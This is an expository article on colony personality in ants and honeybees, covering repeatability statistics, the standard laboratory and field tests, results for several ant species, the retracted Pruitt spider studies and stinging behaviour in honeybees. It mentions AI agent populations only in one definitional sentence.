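# Colony-level personality in ants and honeybees, and whether groups of AI agents could have traits

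## What does it mean to say that a colony has a personality?

Ant and honeybee colonies of the same species do not all behave alike. Some honeybee colonies sting at the slightest disturbance, while others let a beekeeper work at the open hive. Some ant colonies send out many workers to search for food, while others a few metres away send out few. Biologists call such differences colony personality when they last, so that the colony that reacts most strongly in one test tends to do so in the next. The term covers what a colony does as a whole, such as foraging, exploring, moving nest or driving off an intruder. It does not imply that a colony has feelings, and some biologists doubt that "personality" is a good word for it.

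### What a colony is

A typical ant colony contains one or more queens, who lay the eggs, and many more female workers, most or all of them sterile. The workers gather food, feed the larvae, and repair and defend the nest. Colonies vary widely in size and lifespan. *Temnothorax nylanderi*, a small European ant that nests in hollow pieces of wood on the forest floor, has a single queen and several dozen workers. The red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, eats seeds in the deserts of the American Southwest. *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss* (Gordon, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) gives the lifespan of a red harvester ant colony as 20 to 30 years. The workers live for only a year, so a foraging habit that a colony keeps for a decade cannot be the habit of any particular group of workers.

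Different workers do different jobs at the same time, which biologists call division of labour. A worker's job often depends on its age. Young honeybees nurse the larvae inside the hive, and older ones do the riskier work of foraging. In some ants the job also depends on body size. The soldiers of one leafcutter species are more than ten times as large as the smallest workers that tend the brood. In most ant species, however, the workers look alike.

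Nobody directs this work. The queen lays eggs but rarely influences what the workers do. Gordon and colleagues describe how red harvester ants regulate their foraging. Each forager searches until it finds a seed, then carries it back to a chamber just inside the nest entrance. Foragers waiting there touch the returning ants with their antennae, and the more frequent these contacts are, the more likely a waiting ant is to go out. Foragers return sooner when seeds are plentiful, so more ants go out, even though no ant has surveyed the food supply.

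The colony is also the unit that reproduces. A sterile worker leaves no offspring, so its work affects evolution only through the young queens and males that its colony produces. Pinter-Wollman (2012), in *Personality in social insects*, concludes that natural selection acts on differences among colonies. A colony that sends many workers out of the nest will collect more food but lose more workers to predators than one that keeps most of them at home, and the balance between the two helps determine which colony founds new ones. This is the reason for the term superorganism, which treats a colony as a single organism and its workers as the parts. Jandt, Bengston and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural syndromes and social insects*, compare the queen to the germ cells, which give rise to the next generation, and the workers to the other cells of the body. The comparison is imperfect because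 workers of many species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and they sometimes compete with the queen to do so. Selection therefore acts largely, but not only, on whole colonies.

### From animal personality to colony personality

In the study of animals, personality means differences in behaviour between individuals that persist over time or across situations. Most animals become more or less aggressive as food supplies and dangers change, but some remain more aggressive than their neighbours throughout. Colony personality likewise means differences in collective behaviour between colonies that persist over time or across situations. In *Personality of ant colonies*, Horna-Lowell, Neumann and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from collective behaviour, which is anything a colony does as a whole, consistently or not. A single nest move is collective behaviour, but only repeated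 observations of several colonies can show that some move more readily than others.

*Collective personalities* (Wright, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2019) treats personality as a property of a population, in which each colony occupies a point on a spectrum, such as from docile to aggressive. Biologists call that point the colony's behavioural type. One colony studied alone therefore has no measurable personality. Calling a colony "aggressive" compares it with other colonies rather than describing something inside it, and the same colony could rank as docile among more aggressive ones.

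The main reviews agree on this core idea but differ on what kind of consistency they require and which traits they include. Pinter-Wollman looks for consistency across situations, as when one colony has more workers outside the nest than another both while foraging and after a disturbance. She also restricts the term to how a colony carries out and regulates its tasks, leaving aside how much of each task it does. Wright and colleagues require only consistency over time, and they include a broad range of traits: foraging, exploration, boldness, defence, aggressiveness, decision-making, cognition, learning, nest construction and the degree to which a colony divides its labour. The two kinds of consistency need different tests. Giving each colony the same test twice can show whether the differences between colonies last, but not whether a colony that is aggressive towards a strange ant is also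 aggressive in a contest over food.

A behavioural syndrome is a correlation between different behaviours across individuals or colonies. In honeybees and black harvester ants, according to Jandt and colleagues, colonies that send out many workers to forage also send out many to defend the nest. Some biologists use "syndrome" and "personality" interchangeably, but a population can have either one without much of the other. For example, colonies might show lasting differences in both aggression and exploration without the two traits being correlated.

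Researchers have applied the idea to insects, spiders and fish, but it does not require the group's members to be animals. An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, with instructions, tools and often a memory. A population of agents is a set of AI agents that interact and influence one another's behaviour.

### How the idea took shape

Biologists measured lasting differences between colonies well before they called them personality. In 1990 Crosland reported that colonies of the Australian ant *Rhytidoponera confusa* were consistently high or low in aggression towards ants from other nests. In 1991 Gordon described differences in foraging among harvester-ant colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico. Her group has followed that population since 1988, observing about 300 colonies each year. Researchers who worked mostly on solitary animals and on vertebrates separately developed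 the terms "personality" and "syndrome".

The two lines of work came together around 2010. Jandt and colleagues trace their 2014 review to a symposium on behavioural syndromes in social insects, held in Copenhagen in August 2010. Wray, Mattila and Seeley used "collective personalities" in the title of a 2011 honeybee study, and Pinter-Wollman's paper followed in 2012. By 2019, Wright and colleagues had counted more than 100 papers that built on the 2014 review and a companion paper.

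Jonathan Pruitt, a specialist in social spiders, co-wrote both the 2014 and the 2019 reviews. According to McMaster University's *Research Integrity* report, a hearings committee there later found that Pruitt had fabricated and falsified data, and Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023) counted 15 retracted papers. The reviews' definitions do not depend on those data. But Wright and colleagues based their survey on a comparison of social insects and social spiders, so their statement that virtually every study had found repeatable differences between groups is less trustworthy. The case for colony personality therefore has to rest on the ant and honeybee studies.

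### Consistent does not mean unchanging

A colony can change its behaviour a lot and still keep its personality, as long as the other colonies change in a similar way. Horna-Lowell and colleagues give the example of the black harvester ant, *Veromessor andrei*, whose colonies differ consistently in speed and responsiveness but all forage faster in dry conditions.

Suppose that three colonies send out 20, 30 and 40 foragers a minute on a humid day, and 30, 40 and 50 on a dry one. Every colony has sped up by ten, so the order and the gaps between them are the same as before. If the dry-day figures were instead 50, 40 and 30, the average rise would still be ten, but each colony would have the same mean over the two days, 35, and no lasting difference in foraging rate would remain. The colonies would still differ in how they react to dry air. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability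 of behaviour*, similarly note that the flexible behaviour of individual animals can still be repeatable if they all respond to their surroundings in a similar way, but is less repeatable if they respond in different ways.

### Repeatability

The usual measure of consistency is repeatability, the share of all variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between the individuals or groups tested. For colonies the formula is:

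R = variance between colonies / (variance between colonies + variance within colonies)

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. The variance between colonies measures how much the colonies' long-run averages differ, and the variance within colonies measures how much a colony's score varies around its own average from trial to trial. R ranges from 0, when the colonies have no lasting differences, to 1, when each colony's score stays the same in every trial.

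In an invented example, an experimenter scores the aggression of many colonies on several days, and the variance is 4 between colonies and 6 within them. Then R = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4, so 40% of the variation reflects lasting differences between colonies. The other 60% reflects whatever made the same colony's score change from day to day, including measurement error. A single trial is a poor guide to any one colony here, because its score typically misses the colony's true average by about 2.4 points (the square root of 6), while the true averages typically lie only 2 points from the overall mean.

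Averaging several trials makes the measurement more reliable, because the chance effects of single days partly cancel out. With four trials per colony, the within-colony variance of the average falls from 6 to 6/4 = 1.5, and its reliability is 4 / (4 + 1.5), or about 0.73. The equivalent formula in terms of R is 4R / (1 + 3R). Two trials would give 0.57 and ten would give 0.87. The experimenter gets a better estimate of where each colony stands, but the repeatability of the behaviour, R, is still 0.4. The calculation assumes that the chance effects are independent, which fails if a colony is still agitated from the previous test. Extra trials help most when repeatability is low or moderate, as *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* explains for medical research. At an R of 0.85, four trials would raise the reliability only to 0.96.

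An R of 0.4 is ordinary for animal behaviour. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* cites averages of about 0.4 and 0.48 from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. But *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* gives a lower common range of 0.1 to 0.3. Bell and colleagues left colonies and other groups out of their own meta-analysis, so figures like these are only a rough guide for colonies.

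R also depends on which colonies an experimenter chooses and how the test works. A sample of very similar colonies will yield a low R even if each behaves steadily. If all colonies speed up on dry days and the analyst ignores this, the shared change counts as variation within colonies and lowers R. The analyst can use a statistical model to remove such shared effects before calculating R. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues review the resulting variants of R in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*. Two published values of R are therefore not always comparable.

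### Why two trials are not enough

Most studies of animal personality measure each individual only twice, often within a short time. Two trials give a very uncertain estimate of R. If the true R is 0.4 and an experimenter tests 20 colonies twice each, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to about 0.7. That result would be consistent with anything from no lasting differences between colonies to very large ones. Testing 50 colonies twice would narrow the interval to roughly 0.14 to 0.61, and testing the original 20 colonies four times would give about 0.2 to 0.65. The interval can be wide even when R is high. *Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making* reports a repeatability of 0.68 for the swimming speed of guppy shoals, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.82.

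The other weakness is the short gap between trials, which testing more colonies would not fix. A colony tested on two successive Mondays has mostly the same workers, similar hunger and brood of a similar age. If it is fierce both times, the cause may be a temporary state that lasted the week. Bell and colleagues found that repeatability was higher when the interval between observations was short, as we would expect if such states produce some of the apparent consistency. Trials of a colony are more informative when they are far enough apart for new workers to replace the old ones.

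Repeated testing can also change the behaviour it measures. Animals may get used to a test and react less, or become sensitised and react more. Two scores per colony are too few to distinguish a steady decline from random variation. A third and fourth trial, spread over months, would address both problems.

### The standard tests

*Characterizing the Collective Personality of Ant Societies* (2012) gives a good example of such tests in the laboratory. Scharf, Modlmeier and colleagues collected 50 colonies of *Temnothorax nylanderi* in Germany, kept them under standard conditions for about a year and a half, and gave each colony every test twice, a week apart.

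To measure aggression, they put an ant from another colony into the nest, first killing it by freezing so that its own behaviour wouldn't affect the test. At short intervals over five minutes, an observer counted the residents that were only touching the intruder with their antennae and those that were threatening, biting, dragging, holding or stinging it. The colony's score was the percentage of interactions that were aggressive.

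The next day, Scharf and colleagues placed an identical empty nest seven centimetres from the occupied one, which they left intact, and checked 24 hours later whether the colony had moved. A colony scored 0 if it had stayed put, 1 if at least three workers were in the new nest without brood, 2 if workers and brood were living in both nests, and 3 if the old nest was empty. Two further tests measured nest upkeep. In one, the experimenters put three fungus-covered corpses into the nest and timed how long the colony took to remove the first. In the other, they widened the nest entrance from 0.3 to 1.5 centimetres, supplied fine sand, and measured two days later how much of the gap the ants had blocked.

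To test exploration, experimenters usually give a colony access to an empty, unfamiliar space and record how many workers enter and how far they spread. These tests don't always find lasting differences between colonies. *Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation as a potential species coexistence mechanism* compared three kinds of ant and found that exploration was not repeatable in any of them.

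In the field, the simplest measure is a count of foragers. Gordon and colleagues counted the harvester ants that crossed an imaginary line over each foraging trail, in either direction, in 30 seconds. They placed the line at least a metre from the nest mound to exclude ants that were only doing maintenance, and repeated the counts on 7 to 11 days each August. A field count shows what a colony normally does, whereas a laboratory test lets the experimenter present every colony with the same stimulus.

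### What can imitate a personality

A difference in colony size is the most obvious thing to mistake for a difference in personality. A colony of 200 ants can send out more attackers than a colony of 50 even if its workers are no more aggressive, and because it will still be larger next week, the difference will look like a lasting trait. Scharf and colleagues counted the workers in each colony, measured aggression as a percentage, and checked whether size was related to any of the four behaviours. Gordon and colleagues compared each colony's foraging on dry days with its own foraging on humid days. Dividing by the number of workers may not be enough, because size can alter how a colony organises itself. Clonal raider ants divide the task of defence more sharply in larger colonies, according to *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*.

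The choice of workers matters too. If an experimenter removes a few ants, tests each one against a single opponent and adds up the scores, the total describes only those ants, and a different sample might give a different result. Jandt and colleagues warn that even the sum of individual reactions may not match what the colony does, since a few aggressive workers can do most of the fighting. They recommend testing entire colonies, for instance by letting two compete for scarce food or a nest site.

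Season and time of day can create or hide differences in behavior. Jandt and colleagues cite work in which guard bees were more aggressive than nurse bees in summer but indistinguishable from them in winter. If an experimenter tests half the colonies in June and the other half in October, a seasonal difference may be mistaken for a trait. Gordon and colleagues counted all their colonies as quickly as they could each morning and reversed the order from day to day, so that no colony always came first or last.

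Differences between observers are a subtler problem. In the study by Scharf and colleagues, two people scored the colonies, and each colony had the same observer throughout. This keeps disagreements between the observers from making a steady colony look erratic. But if one observer was quicker to count a movement as an attack, all of that person's colonies would have seemed a little more aggressive in both trials, even if the colonies did not actually differ. Rotating the observers, or having them score videos without knowing which colony they are watching, would remove the risk.

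## Do ant colonies differ consistently from one another?

Ant colonies of the same species differ consistently, but only in some of the behaviours biologists have tested. The evidence is clearest for nest building and nest moving. Aggression was consistent in most of the species studied, while studies of exploration have had conflicting results. Most of this evidence comes from studies of 12 to 50 colonies per species, with two to four trials per colony.

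### Building and moving nests

Scharf and colleagues tested 50 colonies of *Temnothorax nylanderi* and found that they were most consistent in repairing their nests. The ants blocked an average of 53% of the widened entrance with sand in the first trial and only 32% a week later, but the colonies that had blocked the most the first time tended to block the most again.

The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.68 between the two trials for sand use, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. With two trials per colony, this correlation is close to the repeatability, except that it ignores any change shared by all colonies, such as the general drop in sand use. For nest relocation, the correlation was about 0.50. About 40% of colonies moved at least three workers into the empty nest within a day. For the removal of fungus-covered corpses, the correlation was about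 0.33. All three results were statistically significant, meaning that if the colonies had no lasting differences, chance alone would produce correlations this strong less than one time in 20.

Current differences in food or shelter cannot explain the results, because the colonies had lived under the same laboratory conditions for so long that more than half of their workers had emerged there. Colony size does not explain them either, since it was unrelated to any of the four behaviours. Inheritance or the colonies' earlier life in the forest might explain them.

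DiRienzo and Dornhaus found something similar in a North American relative (*Temnothorax rugatulus ant colonies consistently vary in nest structure*, 2017). They made colonies build a new nest four times over 12 days, and some colonies tended to build wider walls than others. A week or 12 days is too short for new workers to replace the old ones, so the two studies show that building habits last for a while, but not whether they persist after the workers are replaced.

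*Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences* (Maák, Trigos-Peral and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing that, in the red ant *Myrmica rubra*. The researchers collected 23 colonies from meadows near Kraków, Poland. They took 20 workers and ten larvae from each colony, gave them a day to settle under a small shelter, then removed it and timed how long the workers took to move all the larvae to a new shelter. They did this three times per colony, with different workers and larvae each time.

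The repeatability was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.64. Because the workers changed from trial to trial, the consistency cannot come from a few ants. The workers of a colony must have something in common, such as their genes, their upbringing, the conditions in their nest or the size of their colony. Groups from larger colonies moved their larvae faster, even though every group contained the same number of ants, so colony size probably accounts for part of the 0.41.

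The two kinds of relocation test measure slightly different things. *T. nylanderi* colonies could stay where they were, so their scores measure how willing they were to move. The *M. rubra* groups had lost their shelter and had to move, so their scores measure how quickly they did it.

### Aggression

Aggression was the least consistent of the four behaviours in *T. nylanderi*. The correlation between the two trials was only about 0.22, and the probability of getting one at least that strong by chance was 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. This doesn't show that the colonies were equally aggressive, because the 95% interval, about −0.07 to 0.47, is compatible with anything from no lasting differences to fairly ordinary ones. Chance could also easily explain why the correlation was lower for aggression than for corpse removal (0.33), even though only the one for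 corpse removal was significant.

Scharf and colleagues suggest that aggression and corpse removal are less consistent because only a few specialist workers do them. Some may die between trials, and others may get better with practice. Moving to a new nest involves far more of the colony. In a related species, a third of the workers help recruit nestmates to the new site.

*Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* offers some support for this, reporting that even among clonal raider ants of nearly the same age and genotype, some workers are consistently quicker than others to defend the nest. But a colony with consistent specialists should behave consistently while they live, and many are unlikely to die within a week. Scharf and colleagues did not follow individual workers, so they could not check whether any had died. They also call nest repair a task of the whole colony when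 explaining why it was so repeatable, but elsewhere in the same discussion they list it among the jobs that a small fraction of workers do. A simpler possibility is that 11 brief counts of ants around a corpse, spread over five minutes, are a noisy measure of how aggressive a colony is.

A field study, *Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation as a potential species coexistence mechanism* (2024), found the opposite pattern. Vanessa Menges and three colleagues tested 12 colonies each of *Formica rufibarbis*, the black garden ant *Lasius niger* and the pavement ant *Tetramorium caespitum* in a meadow near Mainz, Germany, where the three species often nest within a metre of one another. They tested the colonies in four rounds between mid-June and early September. To measure aggression, they caught 15 workers at a nest entrance, put them in a small arena with four dead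 ants from distant colonies, and filmed them for three minutes. The score was the proportion of encounters in which the workers bit, dragged or opened their mandibles at a dead ant. Observers scored the videos without knowing which colony they showed.

Aggression was the most repeatable trait overall. Colonies of all three species differed consistently in how they treated dead ants of their own species. *F. rufibarbis* colonies also differed consistently in their aggression towards the other two species, but *L. niger* and *T. caespitum* colonies did not differ consistently in their aggression towards other species. In *L. niger*, aggression towards the same species rose until the middle of July and then fell, but lasting differences between colonies were still detectable.

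Several things could explain why aggression was repeatable in the meadow and not in the laboratory. The meadow colonies were tested four times rather than twice, and more trials make lasting differences easier to detect. They also belonged to a different species and contained thousands of workers rather than a few dozen, so losing a few fighters mattered less. The most important difference may be the setting. Each meadow colony kept the same neighbours, food supply and amount of sunshine all summer, and any of these could make it consistently more or less aggressive. The *T. nylanderi* colonies had spent eighteen months in identical housing, which would have removed most of these influences. An experimenter would have to move the meadow colonies to common conditions and test them again to find out how much of the result was due to the colonies themselves and how much to their locations.

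In *M. rubra*, the colony-level repeatability of aggression was 0.13, the lowest of the five traits that Maák and colleagues measured. They tested 12 foragers from each colony three times each, scoring a worker's first reaction to a dead foreign ant from 0 for fleeing to 3 for biting or stinging. The colony a worker came from accounted for 13% of the variation in scores from single tests, and the rest came from differences between nestmates and changes in the same worker's behaviour. Averaging the scores of 12 workers from each colony, each tested once, would raise the reliability to about 0.64, which is enough to rank colonies roughly.

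But this estimate may be too high. During the tests, the workers chosen from each colony lived together in one small container and took each round of tests on the same day. Anything that disturbed one container would have made those ants behave alike, and the analysis would have counted that similarity as a difference between colonies. The study's nest-moving test was less prone to this problem because each repetition used new ants and a new box.

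### Exploration, hunger and foraging

In the meadow study, colonies showed no repeatable differences in exploration or hunger in any of the three species. To measure exploration, the experimenters surrounded 15 workers with eight spices and counted how often the ants touched them in three minutes. To measure hunger, they offered 15 workers a drop of honey and averaged the number drinking. *L. niger* colonies tended slightly towards consistent differences in hunger, but not significantly.

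In the article's results section, aggression towards the same species was the only trait with significant repeatability in all three species. This contradicts the abstract's claim that all behavioural traits "consistently differed among colonies". The main text describes the strength of the effects only in words, such as "highly repeatable", and the numerical estimates are in a supplement.

These results don't rule out lasting differences in exploration. With 12 colonies and four trials each, a simple analysis would find an estimated repeatability significant only if it was above about 0.2, and it would miss a true repeatability of 0.3 roughly one time in three. It would be unlikely to miss a value of that size in all three species, though. Temperature may also have obscured some differences. All three species explored more in warm conditions, and the experimenters tested the colonies one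 after another in an open tent, so a colony's score partly depended on the temperature during its test.

Other researchers have found consistent exploration, even in one of the same species. Kolay, Boulay and d'Ettorre (2020), in *Regulation of Ant Foraging*, describe a study of *L. niger* in which colonies differed consistently in exploratory activity, and the more exploratory ones found and exploited food sooner. In *M. rubra*, exploration had a colony-level repeatability of 0.18 when experimenters released a single worker from a tube into an unfamiliar box and counted the grid squares it entered. Walking into new territory and inspecting a clove may be different behaviours, in which case the results conflict partly because both are called exploration.

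Colonies differ more reliably in how much they forage. In the meadow, the experimenters put honey beside each nest and counted the ants at the honey half an hour later, in the morning, early afternoon and evening. The counts were highly repeatable in *F. rufibarbis* and less so in *L. niger*. They were not repeatable in *T. caespitum*, but this species eats more seeds than the other two, and so few of its workers came to the honey that the test could hardly have distinguished its colonies. The experimenters did not correct the counts for colony size. Colonies of *T. rugatulus*, fire ants and some harvester ants also differ consistently in foraging effort.

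### Which traits recur across species

The table gathers these results by behaviour. *L. niger* appears in both columns for exploration because two studies of it disagree.

| Behaviour | Lasting differences found in | Not found in |
|---|---|---|
| Nest repair or construction | *T. nylanderi*, *T. rugatulus* | |
| Nest moving | *T. nylanderi*, *M. rubra* | |
| Aggression towards own species | *F. rufibarbis*, *L. niger*, *T. caespitum*, *M. rubra* | *T. nylanderi* |
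| Aggression towards other species | *F. rufibarbis* | *L. niger*, *T. caespitum* |
| Foraging | *F. rufibarbis*, *L. niger*, *T. rugatulus* | *T. caespitum* |
| Exploration | *M. rubra*, *L. niger* | *F. rufibarbis*, *T. caespitum*, *L. niger* |
| Corpse removal | *T. nylanderi* | |
| Hunger | | *F. rufibarbis*, *L. niger*, *T. caespitum* |

The table lists no failures to find consistent differences between colonies in nest building or nest moving, but an empty cell in the right-hand column usually means that few people have looked. Those results come from only three species, two of them closely related. The results for aggression are more mixed, but they cover more species and, in the meadow, a whole summer. Aggression is therefore the better candidate for a trait that ant colonies in general have, although the table includes only six of the more than 16,000 recorded ant species.

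### Do the traits go together?

The subtitle of the 2012 paper on *T. nylanderi*, "Aggressive Colonies Do Not Abandon Their Home", overstates the evidence for a behavioural syndrome linking aggression with staying put. Scharf and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 36% of the variation, had aggression and quick corpse removal at one end and readiness to relocate at the other. But the direct correlation between aggression and relocation was only about −0.25, with a P value of 0.077. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in 13.

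The true correlation between aggression and relocation could still be substantial, because the aggression scores were very noisy and noise weakens measured correlations. Given how poorly the two trials agreed, a true correlation of −0.5 would show up in these data as roughly −0.25. The measured correlation could also overstate the true one, because each relocation test took place the day after an aggression test. A temporary condition of the colony, or its reaction to the intruder, could have affected both scores.

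Scharf and colleagues offer three reasons why fierce colonies might stay put. They may be defending a better nest, they may be reluctant to leave a nest they have put effort into, or the less fierce colonies may leave because they have failed to keep intruders out. The first explanation fits this experiment poorly, since all the colonies lived in identical nests.

Readiness to relocate had one clear correlate, the activity of phenoloxidase, an enzyme in the ants' immune system. In the 21 colonies measured, activity was higher in those that moved more readily, with a correlation of 0.59. The experimenters suggest that moving exposes every member of the colony to infection, whereas the other three tasks expose only a few workers.

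Studies of other species offer little support for the link between aggression and relocation. In *M. rubra*, the correlation between a colony's aggression and the time it took to move was almost zero, although those ants had no choice about moving. In the meadow study, Menges and colleagues found no syndrome within any of the three species.

The best case for a colony-level syndrome comes from *T. rugatulus*. In *Be meek or be bold?*, Bengston and Dornhaus (2014) used field and laboratory tests to measure how much colonies foraged, how they responded to different kinds of food, how active and aggressive they were, and how they reacted to a threat. The colonies ranged from risk-prone to risk-averse, and a colony's willingness to take risks in one situation helped predict what it would do in others.

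Bengston and Dornhaus sampled the species across its North American range and found that behaviour varied with latitude. Colonies from the warmer south were less aggressive than those from cold sites, and they foraged more but over short distances. Horna-Lowell and colleagues compare this with *Temnothorax longispinosus*, a close relative. Its colonies from warm sites are also less aggressive, but the other differences don't match, since these colonies are more exploratory and more vigilant while foraging.

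Variation over such a large area also makes a syndrome harder to interpret. Suppose that southern colonies are both less aggressive and more active near the nest than northern ones. The two traits would then be correlated across the continent, even if they were unrelated among the colonies of any one forest. That correlation would reflect differences between regions. Testing whether a colony's aggression predicts its foraging better than its neighbour's aggression does would require data from within a single site.

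Similarly, a syndrome among workers does not imply one among colonies. The most active workers in every colony might also be the most aggressive, even if the colonies with the most active workers on average are no more aggressive than the rest.

In *Behavioural syndromes at multiple scales in Myrmica ants*, Chapman, Thain and colleagues (2011) looked for syndromes among both workers and colonies. Workers that patrolled outside were bolder, more aggressive and more active than those that cared for the brood. Boldness and aggression were correlated among the patrollers but not among the brood carers. Across colonies, boldness was correlated with sociability.

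Maák and colleagues found a similar contrast nine years later. More active *M. rubra* workers were also more exploratory, with a correlation of 0.91, and somewhat more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.35. Among colonies, activity and exploration were still closely correlated, at 0.89, as one would expect when both scores depend on how much an ant walks. Aggression was no longer clearly related to either. Its correlation with activity was 0.15, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.56. That interval includes the 0.35 found among workers, so the colonies may have had the same syndrome as their workers, and a sample of 23 colonies may have been too small to detect it.

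### The retracted spider studies

Jonathan Pruitt, whose spider data a university committee found to be fabricated, is not an author of any of the ant studies in the table. The fabrication mainly affects research on social spiders. The eight papers in McMaster University's findings include two from 2013, one on how the average and most extreme members of a spider group predict the group's personality, and one on how personality shapes the tasks that spiders take on. Other researchers have since failed to find the link with tasks. *Stability of short-term boldness personality under nutritional and disturbance stress* (Parthasarathy, Friedrich and Schneider, 2026), a paper on an Indian social spider, cites earlier work in which boldness and aggression were unrelated to which jobs spiders did, and in which the differences between spiders faded over longer periods.

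The problems came to light because other scientists could examine the data. In *17 months*, Bolnick (2021) describes what happened from his position as editor of *The American Naturalist*, which had published several of the papers. In late 2019, colleagues told him that many spiders in one data set had exactly the same response times. Pruitt said that spiders tested in the same batch had reacted together, but the duplicates also occurred across batches. In other files, blocks of numbers recurred in supposedly independent replicates. Bolnick notes that journals could check such suspicions more easily if they had required authors to deposit their data. The raw data from the *T. nylanderi* experiment and the meadow study are public, so anyone can run the same checks.

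Pruitt also co-wrote at least two papers on ants, both about *T. longispinosus* and both cited in a 2021 review by Horna-Lowell and colleagues. A 2014 paper reported that colonies made up mostly of aggressive workers defended their nests better. A 2015 paper reported that colonies raised by workers of a slave-making species found new nest sites faster than colonies raised by their own species. Neither is among the eight papers in the university's findings. According to Pennisi (2020), a journalist, the data under suspicion were those Pruitt had collected or curated, and the bylines of the two ant papers don't show who collected their data. Both results need independent replication before anyone builds on them.

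## Why are some honeybee colonies aggressive and others gentle?

Honeybee colonies differ in aggression partly because their workers carry different genes and partly because the workers influence one another. Some bees sting more readily than others, but whether a bee stings also depends on her colony and on what the bees around her are doing. After a few bees sting, others may join the attack.

### Defence and the rest of a colony's behaviour

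*Collective personalities in honeybee colonies are linked to colony fitness* (Wray, Mattila and Seeley, 2011) compared honeybee colonies on a wide range of collective behaviours. The colonies differed consistently in how strongly they defended the hive, how actively they foraged and how they removed their dead. According to Pinter-Wollman, these three traits all correlated with one another, forming a behavioural syndrome.

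Some of the traits were also strongly linked to how productive a colony was and whether it survived the winter. A populous colony can store more honey and send out more defenders, so colony size could produce these links even if aggression had no effect on survival.

Defence and foraging go together across colonies, even though a bee chasing an intruder can't collect nectar. Most colonies appear to forage less while under attack, according to Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*. But a colony whose foraging drops by half during an attack may still send out more foragers and more defenders than its neighbours.

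### How an attack builds

An attack usually starts with the guards, a small group of middle-aged bees that stand at the hive entrance and inspect arrivals. Only about 15% of bees ever become guards, and they do the job briefly. When a large animal approaches, some bees raise the alarm by lifting the abdomen, exposing the sting and fanning their wings. This spreads alarm pheromone, a mixture of more than 40 compounds. They often do this while running into the hive, where their nestmates can't see the threat. Some bees respond by stinging or chasing the animal, and biologists call these bees soldiers.

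Stinging also spreads the alarm. A honeybee's sting is barbed, so it lodges in a mammal's skin and tears out of the bee, killing it. The detached sting keeps pumping venom and releasing pheromone, which marks the animal as a target and attracts more bees.

Suppose 10 bees sting unprompted and each sting prompts an average of 0.5 more. The first 10 stings lead to 5 more, those lead to 2.5, and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. If each sting prompted 0.8 more, the total would be 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. One colony could therefore mount much larger attacks than another with the same number of first attackers because its bees respond somewhat more strongly to the pheromone.

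Real attacks do not keep growing in this way. Bees become more likely to sting as the pheromone gets stronger, but above a certain concentration they become less likely to. Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues suggest that this decline may stop a colony from wasting workers on an animal that others are already driving off, or that bees may have met such high concentrations too rarely to evolve a response to them.

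The guards' role is less clear than this account suggests. In one simulated attack that Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of the guards stung, and the observers did not see them spreading pheromone. Yet fewer bees stung when the experimenters removed the guards beforehand.

Colonies differ in how readily their bees sting without alarm pheromone and in how strongly they respond to it. Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues compiled tests of 30 colonies from four countries, in which pairs of bees faced a rotating dummy in a small arena. Without the pheromone, the proportion of pairs in which at least one bee stung ranged from 0 to 81% across colonies. Adding the pheromone's main component made little difference in some colonies and more than doubled the proportion in others. In one colony, the proportion rose from 0 to 83%. Chance explains some of this spread, since only a sample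 of each colony's bees was tested.

These differences matter for interpreting field tests, which usually measure the whole response at once. One common method is to dangle a piece of dark suede in front of the hive and count the stings left in it. A colony with many bees that sting unprompted could leave as many stings as one with few such bees but a strong response to the alarm. Another common method is to photograph the hive entrance, put a strip of paper with alarm pheromone there, and take a second photograph a minute later. *Substantial variation in larval honey bee nutrition within and among Apis mellifera colonies* used this method on 36 colonies in Kentucky, scoring each by the increase in the number of visible bees, which is negative if they retreat.

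In a small comparison of two European subspecies, Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues moved a suede flag up and down in front of five colonies of *Apis mellifera carnica* and seven of *A. m. mellifera*. Both subspecies had similar numbers of bees at the entrance beforehand, but during the test more *mellifera* bees actively spread pheromone, and they left more stings in the flag. More frequent alarms may have caused the stronger attack, but the subspecies could also differ in other ways that affect stinging.

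### Are individual bees consistently aggressive?

In *Consistency and individuality of honeybee stinging behaviour across time and social contexts*, Kannan, Galizia and Nouvian (2025) tested bees from ten colonies at the University of Konstanz, Germany. They put each bee into a round arena 14 centimetres wide with a rotating dummy that had a feather attached, and recorded whether she tried to sting it within three minutes. The dummy had no leather cover, so the bees kept their stings and could take the test again. Each bee had four trials, 30 to 40 minutes apart. Some bees faced the dummy alone and others faced it in pairs, with either the main component of alarm pheromone or an odour-free control.

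Single bees without the pheromone stung in 40% of trials. If all 154 of them had been equally likely to sting, about 20 bees (0.6⁴, or 13%) would have been expected never to sting in their four trials, and about 4 (0.4⁴, or 2.6%) to sting every time. Kannan and colleagues found significantly more of both.

Of the bees that stung in at least one of the first two trials, 75% stung again in the last two, compared with 51% expected by chance. Of those that did not sting in the first two, 88% did not sting in the last two either, compared with 49% expected. Even one trial was informative, since 73% of the bees that stung in the first trial also stung in the second, compared with 43.5% expected.

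This is good evidence that bees differ, but all four trials took place in just over two hours. A temporary state could have lasted that long, and Kannan and colleagues found signs of one. Bees were less likely to change their behaviour between consecutive trials than between trials further apart. Hunger probably wasn't the cause, because the bees had unlimited sugar water between trials.

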